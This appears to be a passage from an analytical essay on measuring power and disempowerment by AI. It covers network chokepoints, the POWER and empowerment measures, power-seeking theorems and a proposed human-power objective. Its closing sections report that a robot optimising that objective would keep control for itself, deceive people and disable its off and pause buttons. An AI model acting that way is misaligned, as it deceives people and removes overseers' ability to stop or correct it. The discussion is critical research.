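Petras argues that large companies had this kind of reach in New Haven. A company that left would take jobs, tax revenue and the shops' customers with it. On his account, the redevelopment programme began because companies were thinking of leaving and politicians wanted to keep them. If so, the successful proposals that gave the mayor a high score were partly a response to the companies' power, which the tally did not count. But Petras offers little evidence about what prompted the programme. Domhoff agrees that business wanted redevelopment but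 attributes its timing to a change in federal law in 1954, a court ruling and the state's decision to pay for a highway.

If we trace dependence far enough, everyone affects everything. A baker affects a hospital because nurses eat bread. So a measure has to specify how much the dependent area would lose. Suppose an area's output falls by 80 percent without electricity, and a second area's output would fall by half if the first one failed completely. If losses pass on in proportion, a power cut would reduce the second area's output by 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, through this chain alone. If each link passed on only a tenth of the loss, three links would pass on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent of the original loss, which we could safely ignore.

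The length of the interruption matters too. A hospital with fuel for three days loses little in a one-hour power cut and a great deal in a month-long one, although it might find another fuel supplier in that time. A claim that the company can affect hospitals therefore needs to specify how long the interruption lasts.

### Links, position and withdrawal

Network theory has several measures of how much a system depends on one of its members. The simplest is the number of links the member has. Another, called betweenness, is how often the member lies on the shortest route between two others. A third is the fraction of the network that stops working when the member withdraws.

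A hypothetical country has four banks in the north and four in the south. Each bank is linked directly to the other three in its region. A clearing house is linked to two northern and two southern banks, and payments between the regions have to go through it.

The clearing house differs from the four banks that deal with it directly in its position, since it and each of those banks have four links. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight banks, 16 have one bank in each region, and the clearing house lies between the banks in all 16. If it shut down, those pairs, 57 percent of the total, could no longer pay each other. If one of those four banks shut down instead, the other seven could still all pay each other.

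Now suppose two banks that deal with the clearing house, one northern and one southern, set up a slower route between them through two foreign banks. The clearing house is still on the shortest route for all 16 pairs, so its betweenness has not changed. But if it shut down, no pair would lose contact, and payments between the regions would take only one to three extra steps. Betweenness therefore shows how much traffic an agent handles, but not its power to stop that traffic, which depends on the alternative routes.

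Large networks often have a few hubs with far more links than the other members. Réka Albert and colleagues showed in 2000 that such networks stay largely connected after random failures but break up quickly when someone removes the hubs. The hubs are therefore valuable to anyone who wants to put pressure on the other members.

### How states use hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe two ways a state can exploit a hub. It can collect information from the hub's traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can make the hub cooperate. They argue that the United States can use both effects in financial messaging if its allies agree, but only the panopticon effect on the internet, where it can require companies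 to hand over information but lacks the institutions to demand that they cut off another country. A state can therefore observe what happens in an area without being able to stop it, and a count that records only whether a state affects an area would hide this difference.

The disconnection of Iranian banks from SWIFT in 2012 shows both the power and the limits of a chokepoint. SWIFT is a bank-owned cooperative in Belgium that carries messages about payments between banks around the world but does not move the money itself. NSI's *Weaponized Interdependence*, a summary of a talk by Newman, puts its traffic at almost 30 million transactions a day. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace the funding of terrorism. By early 2012 the US Congress was considering penalizing SWIFT if it kept serving sanctioned Iranian banks. In March the European Union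 ordered SWIFT to stop serving them, and it disconnected them. Iranian companies then found it much harder to receive money for exports or pay for imports, and some turned to gold and barter.

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and early the next year SWIFT reconnected most of the banks. Newman credits the financial sanctions with getting Iran to sign. They probably helped, but the European Union had also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so it is hard to say how much the loss of SWIFT contributed.

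In May 2018 the United States left the agreement and announced that its sanctions would return. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including those with no presence in America. France's finance minister complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". That November SWIFT again suspended Iranian banks, although European governments wanted trade to continue. So the United States seems to have needed its allies' consent less than Farrell and Newman's general account implies.

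The United States put pressure on one messaging company, and this affected Iranian trade in goods from oil to machine parts. The pressure would count as one area if we listed only those in which American officials acted directly, but as many if we counted every area that changed in Iran.

Chokepoints can also lose their force. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman criticise, expected global networks to have several competing hubs and the gaps between them to fill in over time. Each use of a chokepoint gives its victims a reason to build another route. Farrell and Newman (2019) mention in *Introducing a New Paper on 'Weaponized Interdependence'* that European policy experts were calling for financial channels outside American control. France, Germany and Britain set one up for trade with Iran. It handled very little before its owners closed it in 2023,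 so at least in this case the hub was very hard to replace.

### Does wide reach mean global power?

The number of areas an agent directly affects may be a poor guide to its power, because it doesn't measure how much the agent affects each area or whether it can stop activity in others. Suppose there are eight equally important areas. An AI writing assistant influences 1 percent of the outcomes in each, perhaps by making some arguments sound better than others. An electricity company directly affects only energy, which it fully controls, but a long power cut would stop 70 percent of the activity in each of the other seven areas.

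| | AI writing assistant | Electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Areas it affects directly | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Average direct effect | 1 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Average effect including dependence | 1 percent | about 74 percent |

The last figure for the company is (1 + 7 × 0.7)/8. By the plain count, the writing assistant has global power and the company has local power, but the company ranks higher once we include strength and dependence.

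But 74 percent overstates what the company can do, because it can stop most activities but not direct them. It can prevent a newspaper from printing but cannot write the articles. It could threaten to cut the newspaper off unless the editor prints what it wants, which would turn a power to stop into power-over. The threat works only if the editor believes it and has no generator. The company would also lose a customer each time it carried out a threat, and a government might send in troops if it threatened everyone at once.

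The 1 percent figure may understate the writing assistant's power. If the assistant moved one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other, a candidate who would have lost by 49.6 to 50.4 percent would win by 50.6 to 49.4. Small effects in the same direction can decide close contests in many areas, so an average across outcomes is a poor measure of their importance.

### What the weights would need

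Weights can solve the problem of splitting and merging if the parts of an area together weigh as much as the whole. For example, if the economy has a weight of 40 and the armed forces, the government and the media have 20 each, then splitting the economy into five parts divides its 40 among them. The software company scores 40 and the general scores 60 on both lists. We also have to measure how much of each area an agent affects. Otherwise, an agent that affected only one bank would score the full 40 on the list that treats the economy as a single area.

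The order now depends on the weights. If the economy had a weight of 70 and the others 10 each, the company would lead by 70 to 30. So the weights need a basis other than the preferences of whoever chooses them. Spending is the easiest basis to measure, but it makes courts and elections look trivial because they cost little. Weighting areas by the hours people spend on them would give more weight to family life but still very little to courts. One could also ask people what matters most to them. Dahl chose his areas partly for their apparent importance, and Petras objected that such judgments may reflect what informants happen to know and what powerful interests have taught them to care about. That objection would be especially serious for an agent that influences the media, since it might be able to lower the weight people give to the areas it controls.

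Sales are a reasonable basis for weighting industries when disturbances are small, but not for judging an agent that could shut down an entire industry on which others depend. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small change in an industry's productivity affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales. If electricity sales equal 4 percent of national output, a 1 percent fall in the industry's productivity lowers output by about 0.04 percent. Extending this rule to a total loss of electricity would predict a fall of only 4 percent, which is far too low. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that the effect of a large shock also depends on how easily others can find substitutes.

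Fixed weights cannot account for substitutes, because the importance of one area depends on what happens in the others. Suppose a town can heat its homes with either gas or electricity. An agent that can cut off only one of them has little power over the town in winter, but an agent that can cut off both could make the town uninhabitable. Adding the small scores for gas and electricity would understate that power, so one has to estimate what would happen if everything the agent controls stopped at once.

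## How do formal measures count the goals an agent could reach?

One can count the outcomes an agent could bring about instead of listing the areas it affects. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu set three conditions for a rule that ranks sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. The first is that all sets with only one option offer the same freedom. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more. They proved that the only rule that meets all three conditions is to rank the sets by how many options they contain.

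Together, the conditions have odd results, though each sounds harmless. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only in a blue car. They are equally free under the first condition. If both are then also offered a red car, they are still equally free under the third condition, although the first traveller can choose between rail and road and the second only between two colours of car. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the rule also treats a choice among three terrible options as equal to a choice among three wonderful ones. Used to measure power, the rule would rank a clerk who can choose among a hundred typefaces for a letter above a president who can choose between war and peace.

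AI researchers have developed two more refined measures of optionality. POWER measures how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives, regardless of its goals.

### Averaging over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER for a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. The model has a set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the next state, or the chance of each possible next state. In chess, a state would be the position on the board and whose turn it is, and an action would be a legal move.

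A reward function R stands for a goal by giving each state a number. An agent collects the reward of every state it passes through, but a reward t steps in the future counts only γ^t times as much as one now. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and agents with a higher γ are more patient. V*(s, γ) is the largest total the agent could expect for goal R if it started in state s and always chose perfectly. POWER is then

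POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* for a single goal measures only how well placed the agent is to achieve that goal. A man outside a locked museum, for example, is very well placed if his only goal is to stand there. Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average V* over a distribution of reward functions.

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The weights on the future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor at the front divides by this sum to give a weighted average reward per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all the rewards do.

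### A dead end, a loop and a real choice

Turner and colleagues compare three positions in a small example where each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the factor at the front equals 1 and the following steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

The first position is a dead end, such as being switched off for good. The agent gets the same reward at every step whatever it does. This reward averages 0.5, so POWER here is 0.50.

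In the second position the agent can stay where it is, with reward x, or visit a neighbouring state with reward y, but after each visit it has to come straight back. If y is larger, the best plan is to alternate, so the visits fall on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The weights of those steps add up to 2/3, and the returns get the remaining 1/3. If x is larger, the agent stays put. Either way its score is 2/3 of the larger reward plus 1/3 of x. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, and x averages 1/2, so its POWER in this position is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.61.

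In the third position, the agent can reach either of two states and stay there as long as it likes. It gets the larger of the two states' rewards at every step, so its POWER is 2/3.

The order matches how most people would rank the three positions. The measure also accounts for how long an option lasts, which a count of neighbouring states would not. With γ = 0.99, the other two scores stay the same, but the POWER of the position with the imperfect loop falls to about 0.58 because a patient agent gets less out of a state it has to keep leaving.

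A measure that assumes an agent chooses perfectly can overstate the agent's power. Some sequence of actions would lead anyone to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that replaces the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. Their example has five final outcomes, two of which are reached through two particular actions hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones. If the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing scores 0.5, one that has found the three easy outcomes scores 0.75, and one that knows everything scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

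Under this version, an agent can gain power by learning alone. An AI system that discovered a flaw in a bank's software would become more powerful even if the bank and the system's access to it stayed the same. This seems a clear improvement for judging real agents, but it requires finding out what the agent knows.

### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the other measure in *Empowerment*, in 2005. They wanted a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. They were partly inspired by the board game Othello, where players do better on average if they keep many moves available. But they saw that counting actions doesn't measure control, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results at different times.

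They therefore borrowed a quantity from the theory of communication. Imagine that the agent uses its actions to send a message to its own sensors. Empowerment is the most information the message could carry:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A.

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the sensors register after those n steps, and I(A; S) is the average amount of information, in bits, that S gives about A. One bit is the amount gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

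If an agent has four buttons and each turns on a different lamp, the lamp shows which button it pressed, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four buttons deal a random card from the same pack, the card gives no information about which button it pressed, so its empowerment is 0 bits even though every press has an effect. If the agent has two buttons, and each turns on its own lamp 90 percent of the time and the other button's lamp the remaining 10 percent, the agent has partial control and its empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

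Because of the maximum, this measures the power an agent has, whether or not the agent uses it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in their introduction, also called *Empowerment*, that the measure concerns how the agent could affect the world.

A more awkward part of the definition is that it counts only effects the agent's own sensors can detect. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, since the page looks the same afterwards but the reader can feel which hand moved. They decided that only what the agent perceives should count, so a person has no empowerment over one of their own neurons if only a neurosurgeon can see it fire. This makes sense for guiding a robot, which can't respond to effects it doesn't notice, but it would miss much of the power that matters for disempowerment. The upstream farmer who diverts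 a river may never notice the dry fields below, and the definition would then leave those fields out. An outsider's measurements can replace the agent's sensors, but then the outsider has to decide what to measure.

### Where the measures disagree

Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that empowerment gives the wrong answer in some simple cases. One problem is that it depends on n, the number of steps considered. Suppose a courier leaves a depot, visits either of two shops and then has to return. He could be at either shop after any odd number of steps, so his empowerment is 1 bit, but he must be at the depot after any even number, so it is 0. Empowerment therefore keeps alternating between these values as n increases. POWER avoids this problem because it includes all future steps at once, but someone still has to choose γ, which sets how much the distant future counts.

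Empowerment can also fail to reflect control over the route to an outcome. Suppose two colleges teach only law and medicine. Students at the strict college must permanently keep the subject they choose in the first year, while students at the flexible one can choose again after the first year and must then keep that choice. At any future time, a student at either college could be studying either subject, so empowerment is 1 bit at both. But with γ = 0.5 and an independent random reward for each subject in each phase, POWER is about 0.62 at the strict college and 0.67 at the flexible one.

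This objection is easier to answer than the one about the courier. We can measure information about the whole path instead of the final state. The strict college, which offers two paths, then scores 1 bit, and the flexible one, which offers four, scores 2 bits. Turner and colleagues accept that such an adjustment might work, and Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for it in 2005.

A measure that considers the whole path still counts trivial options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches that do nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories and gives 9 bits of empowerment. The second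 lets the person attain one of four goals at one of the three steps, or attain none, which allows only 13 histories and gives about 3.7 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore provide the switches.

POWER can avoid this mistake if the distribution of goals gives the switches no weight, but then the answer depends on the distribution. If we were certain that an agent wanted only to be switched off, the dead end would give it the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues prove a result that does not rely on any one distribution. It applies when the options in one state include a copy of those in another, possibly under different names. For any distribution of goals, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states give the state with more options the higher POWER as give it the lower.

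The theorem supports the ranking of the dead end, the loop and the lasting choice even if we don't know what the agent wants. But reassigning rewards treats all states as interchangeable. If the clerk with his hundred typefaces and the president with her two policies can each make one lasting choice, the clerk's hundred options contain a copy of the president's two, so he counts as more powerful. To avoid this result, we have to judge which outcomes matter.

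### Scores depend on the description

Suppose an agent can keep a town's electricity either on or off. With independent random rewards, its POWER is 2/3. Now suppose the model splits "off" into two states, one with the main switch pointing left and one with it pointing right. The agent's POWER rises to 3/4, the average of the largest of three random rewards. Its empowerment also rises, from 1 bit to about 1.6, if the sensors register the switch's position. Yet the agent can do nothing new to the town.

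Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same weakness against the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. The argument for that claim represents shutdown as one state with no way out. Thorstad replaces this state with Dreamland, a closed network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the agent can stay in any of them, its POWER there is 0.9, well above the 0.67 of an agent with a real choice between two lasting states. One could reply that a sensible agent would value the nine states alike because they are so similar. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that accepting it means no longer counting states, which the original argument relied on.

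Empowerment has a similar problem with resolution. A dial with ten positions gives an agent log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of empowerment, and a continuous dial would give it infinitely many if the sensors were perfect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) therefore adds sensor noise to keep the result finite. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) includes the resolution and the time horizon among the conditions that determine an agent's empowerment. Results can then be compared between models that follow the same conventions, but the modeller still chooses those conventions.

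### Ten areas or one dimmer switch

An agent can score high on either measure without having global power. A model of a room with two light switches has four states. An agent that can set both switches as it likes and leave them that way has a POWER of 4/5, the maximum in that model, because it can always reach the best state and stay there. A ruler who controlled every country but one would score below the maximum in a model of the whole world.

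A model can distinguish local from global power only if it includes areas the agent does not control. Suppose it has ten areas with two settings each, which gives 1,024 states. The agent can immediately set the areas it controls and keep them that way, while the others stay as they are. We can either give each of the 1,024 states its own random reward, or give each setting of each area a random reward and make a state's reward the average over its ten areas.

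| Areas controlled | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, one reward per state | POWER, rewards averaged over areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.67 |

Empowerment works well here because it rises by one bit for each extra area the agent controls. POWER with one reward per state is less useful, since it is already close to its limit when the agent controls half the areas. The best of 32 random rewards is nearly as high as the best of 1,024. Averaging the rewards over the areas fixes this, and each extra area then raises POWER by 1/60.

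Suppose an agent controls only the lighting, but the model describes it with 1,024 levels of brightness. The agent's empowerment is 10 bits, the same as that of the agent that controls all ten areas, and with one reward per state its POWER is at least as high. Only the averaged version gives the agent that controls everything a higher score, 0.67 compared with 0.55. In that version, the lighting contributes at most a tenth of the total, however finely the model describes it.

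So POWER can work as a measure of scope if the goals give each area a fixed share of the reward. But somebody has to choose those shares, which is the same problem as choosing how to weight the areas. The formal measures do show what an agent could do within each area. Unlike fixed weights, they can also account for substitutes, such as gas and electricity for heating a town, as long as the model includes both.

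### When there are other agents

In their basic form, both measures treat other people as part of the environment. A smuggler's POWER, for example, is high if we assume the customs officers are asleep and low if we assume they are awake. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the usual definition of empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. Other agents can also reduce an agent's empowerment just by being hard to predict. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports this effect in simulations, where agents that maximised their own empowerment avoided colliding with one another.

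Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner extended POWER to games with several players in 2021. They defined a player's power as the most it could expect to win, given how everyone else is playing, averaged over the goals it might have. They then looked at constant-sum games, where the players' winnings always add up to the same total, so one can gain only if another loses.

In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. One wins 1 point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both choose heads or tails at random, each can expect half a point whatever they do, so their powers add up to 1. But if the matching player always shows heads, the opponent could win every time by showing tails, so the opponent's power rises to 1. The matching player's power stays at 0.5 because the opponent is still choosing at random. Their powers now add up to 1.5, although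 there is only one point to win.

Stavrianos and Turner proved that the players' powers in such games always add up to at least the total available, and equal it only when no player could do better by changing strategy. This is because each player's best reply wins at least as much as their current strategy, and the winnings from all the current strategies add up to the total. So power is strictly scarce only when no player can exploit another's strategy. When people behave predictably, someone else can gain power over the outcome before those people lose any by this measure.

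Few real situations are constant-sum, so in 2022 Edouard Harris tested what happens when agents' goals are merely different. He simulated a human and an AI moving around a small grid, each with goals that depended on both their positions. He assumed that the AI learned much faster than the human, so it could work out the best response to whatever the human did. When the two shared goals, the positions with high POWER for the AI were also good for the human. When he drew their goals independently, the positions that were better for the AI tended to be worse for the human, even though the goals had not been chosen to conflict.

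This suggests that an AI system could reduce people's options without having goals opposed to theirs, but the result comes from a tiny world and depends on assuming that the goals concern both agents' positions. If the human cared only about his own position and the AI could not block his way, the AI's goals would not affect his POWER. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

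### The measure and the prediction

Most criticism of this work concerns the prediction that AI systems will seek power, not the measure. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system an incentive to take over the world. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Most ways of shuffling the moral value of our options would favour harming an old lady over helping her, but that gives us no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. He adds that keeping some options open is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. Turner later wrote that perfectly optimal behaviour has little relevance to what training produces, and worried that his paper had misled people about this. These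 objections seem right about the theorems, which don't cover which goals developers will give their systems. But one can measure how much a position would allow an agent to do without predicting whether the agent will try to reach it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is the better move for two thirds of goals because the first is a detour. Two of Thorstad's points do affect the measure. The Dreamland example shows how much the measure depends on how the states are described. And a rise in an agent's POWER does not mean that anyone else has lost any, since the agent might use its better position to save the whales.

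## How can the power left to people be measured directly?

To find out how much power people have lost to an AI system, one can measure what they can still attain, without measuring the system's own options. The system could gain a lot of power without taking any from people, for example by finding a source of energy that nobody else was using. It could also take power from people and gain little. If it corrupted a country's electoral rolls, the voters would lose the ability to choose a government, but the system might be no better able to choose one itself.

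Sen argued for something similar in welfare economics. His capability approach judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, not only by what they earn or how content they feel. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. A person who uses a wheelchair may be able to do less than a neighbour with the same income if all the buses have steps.

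In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a measure of people's power that an AI system could calculate and try to increase. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they credit Sen with the inspiration and derive most of the formula from axioms.

### From goals to one person's power

A goal here is any condition that a person might want the world to meet, such as their having a job in a certain town. The calculation starts by giving the person a score C for each possible goal:

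- C = 1 if they have already attained it;
- C = 0 if no steps remain and they have not attained it;
- otherwise, C = γ × the average of C over the possible next states.

As with POWER, γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and a person is certain to attain a goal in two steps, C is 0.81. If they have a 50% chance of attaining it then, and no chance later, C is about 0.41.

These chances depend on how everyone behaves, so a model has to specify what the person would do if they had this goal, what other people do (averaged over the goals they might have), and what the AI system does. If a bank's AI system would reject all of someone's loan applications, their C for owning a house may be close to 0 even though the law allows them to buy one.

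The person's power, in bits, is then

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …),

with one term for each goal and an exponent ζ greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of 2. A person who can attain either of two goals for certain then has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A person who can pursue any of four goals, but has only an even chance of attaining whichever they pick, has log₂(4 × 1/4), or 0 bits. With an exponent of 1 they would both have 1 bit, so the exponent determines how little unreliable options count. These sums leave out discounting and the goal that a person has already attained just by being in their present state. Counting that goal would raise the scores to about 1.6 bits and 1 bit.

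The axioms for C allow many formulas besides simple discounting, and Heitzig and Potham admit that they picked the simplest. The axioms for I are much more restrictive. Four of them require that all goals count alike, that a better chance at any goal means more power, that a goal with the same C in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher, and that adding an impossible goal changes nothing. Together they force I to depend on a sum with one term per goal. Under another axiom, a person gains power when some of their chance moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so each term has to rise faster and faster as C rises. Each term has to be a power of C if delaying all goals equally must never change a ranking. The logarithm follows from requiring a person's power in two unconnected situations to add up. For example, someone who can choose among four jobs (2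 bits) and, independently, among eight flats (3 bits) has 32 combinations to choose from (5 bits).

The main argument for an exponent of 2 is symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes happens scores log₂ k, and a person with no influence over a random draw among them scores −log₂ k. But a person with no influence over an outcome that is certain scores 0. So a prisoner whom the guards move at random among eight cells has −3 bits, and one who is always kept in the same cell has 0, although neither has any say in where they are held. Empowerment would be 0 for both. An AI system that made people's lives more predictable could therefore raise their scores without giving them more control.

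### From one person to many

Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people, I₁, I₂ and so on, into an aggregate:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …).

The parameter ξ sets how much extra weight the aggregate gives to people with little power. With ξ = 1, the aggregate for two people with 3 bits each is −log₂(1/8 + 1/8), or 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, it is −log₂(1/64 + 1), or about −0.02, although the total is still 6 bits.

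Several of the axioms resemble those for one person. Everyone counts equally, and people whose power is the same in two situations don't affect how those situations rank. The distinctive axiom is that adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, which keeps the most powerful from dominating the score. The exponential terms follow from this axiom, a rule about delays, and either a dislike of inequality or a limit on trading one person's power for another's. These axioms allow any ξ above 0, but the 2025 paper recommends at least 1.

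| ξ | 3 bits each | 6 bits and 0 bits | People whose gains can never make up for one person's last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.0004 | 3 |

The last column assumes that everyone starts with 1 bit, a single choice between two certain goals, and that one person loses theirs. With ξ = 0.5, raising one other person to about 2.6 bits makes up for the loss. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person is enough, but raising two others to just over 2 bits each would be. In general, no gains to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer others can make up for the loss of one person's last choice. Extending this protection to gains by everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33. The recommended minimum is therefore a much weaker safeguard in a country than in a household.

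The score also falls whenever the population grows, because each person adds a term to the sum. Two people with 3 bits each score 2, while eight score 0. Dropping people from the sum when they die would therefore raise the score. One could instead keep the dead in the sum with no power, or compare dates using a fixed list of people. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with who counts as human, but don't settle them.

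A bigger problem for judging scope is that the aggregate doesn't show how many people have lost power. Suppose 1,000 people have 10 bits each and ξ is 1. P falls by 1.02 if one person loses all 10 bits, and by exactly 1 if everyone loses half their goals. Publishing the distribution of individual scores alongside the aggregate would be better.

An AI system can easily make this distribution less equal while serving someone well. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would be under a reference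 assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, though more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

These percentages show how often bystanders lost power, but not how much they lost. The simulated bystanders also never adapted to the assistant, whereas a real team would book earlier. Yang and colleagues measured the information in what people did, not the most information their actions could convey, so a bystander with many unused options could score low. Still, the result is a good reason to measure everyone's power and not just the users'.

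Reducing inequality in power doesn't always mean sharing resources equally. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a person's power in bits is the square of their share of a resource. An equal split gives two people a quarter of a bit each, and P is −0.75. Giving everything to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with 0, and P rises to −0.58. An AI system maximising P would therefore give one person everything, even with ξ = 1. This happens only when power rises much faster than resources, as it might if half a ticket out of a besieged city were worthless.

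### Later power and uncertain power

The long-term score L combines the aggregates at successive steps, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on:

L = −log₂ of the average, over possible futures, of (2^(−ηP₀) + γ × 2^(−ηP₁) + γ² × 2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ.

Here γ is the AI system's own discount rate, which can differ from a person's. The axioms allow formulas that penalise, reward or ignore unevenness, both over time and across uncertain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham choose to penalise it in both cases, by setting η and ρ above 0. With both parameters equal to 1 and no discounting, an aggregate of 2 at two successive steps gives an L of 1, while 4 followed by 0 gives about −0.09. For a single step, a certain aggregate of 2 gives an L of 2, while an even gamble between 4 and 0 gives 0.91.

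Discounting matters for premise 5 of Carlsmith's argument because that premise is about permanent disempowerment. If each step is a year and γ is 0.99, a year of disempowerment a century from now counts 37 percent as much as one today, and one five centuries from now counts less than 1 percent as much. Anyone using L to judge whether a loss is permanent would want γ to be very close to 1.

L can also account for a person's dependence on the AI system. The system's behaviour is part of the model, so a person whose assistant reliably does whatever they ask gets credit for everything it can do. Heitzig and Potham suggest including some chance in the model that the system stops working or becomes corrupted. If a person has 10 bits with the assistant and 3 bits without it, a 10 percent chance that it stops working lowers their score for a single step from 10 to about 6.2.

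### What people can only do together

Individual power scores may miss the abolition of elections. Suppose a million and one people choose between two candidates, and we model everyone except one woman as voting at random. Her vote raises her candidate's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 50.04 percent. If the only goals are "the first candidate wins" and "the second candidate wins", her power is about −0.998 bits. If an AI system abolished the election and picked the winner by tossing a coin, her power would be −1 bit. Each voter would lose only about 0.002 bits, although together they would have lost all control over who governs them.

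Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure a group's power by asking what its members could attain if they shared a goal. The million and one voters would then together have 1 bit while the election existed and −1 bit after the coin toss replaced it. This measure would reflect the loss, but somebody would have to choose which groups to measure, and even 30 people can form over a billion. Some measure of collective power seems essential if disempowerment includes losing the ability to direct the course of civilisation.

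### What an AI system might do to raise the score

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. The human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that the human could not open. The robot didn't know which square the human wanted, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how a human would try to reach each square, then learned by trial and error which of its actions increased the human's long-term power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

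This evidence is encouraging but very limited. There was only one human, so the robot never had to trade one person's power against another's. The paper also reports no comparison with a robot pursuing a different objective, and a robot that maximised the human's empowerment would presumably have opened the door too.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what such a robot would do in other simple situations, and some of the results are worrying. In one example, the robot opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. The human can read the labels on fewer than half the switches. The robot hands over only those switches and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would take time without helping the human. If a box has ten switches and four readable labels, the human gains control of four parts of the world and the robot gains six.

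The robot may also deceive people. Suppose two people each have one goal and can insist or give way. If both give way, each has a 3 in 4 chance of success. If only one gives way, that person's chance is 1 in 3 and the other is certain to succeed. If both insist, each has a 1 in 6 chance. When they predict each other correctly, one insists and the other gives way, and with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1 the aggregate is about −3.3. If the robot persuades each of them that the other will insist, both give way and the aggregate rises to about −1.8. The 2025 paper suggests this better result might even justify the deception.

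Another problem is that the robot may stop people from switching it off. In an example from Heitzig and Potham (2026), the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100. The robot disables a button that would destroy it unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to press it. It also disables a pause button unless it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven.

Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these behaviours are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But that defence depends on the formula being right, and they say it almost certainly misses some important aspects of power. This is why their robot maximises "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always. However, a robot that sometimes picks a low-scoring action will occasionally pick a disastrous one.

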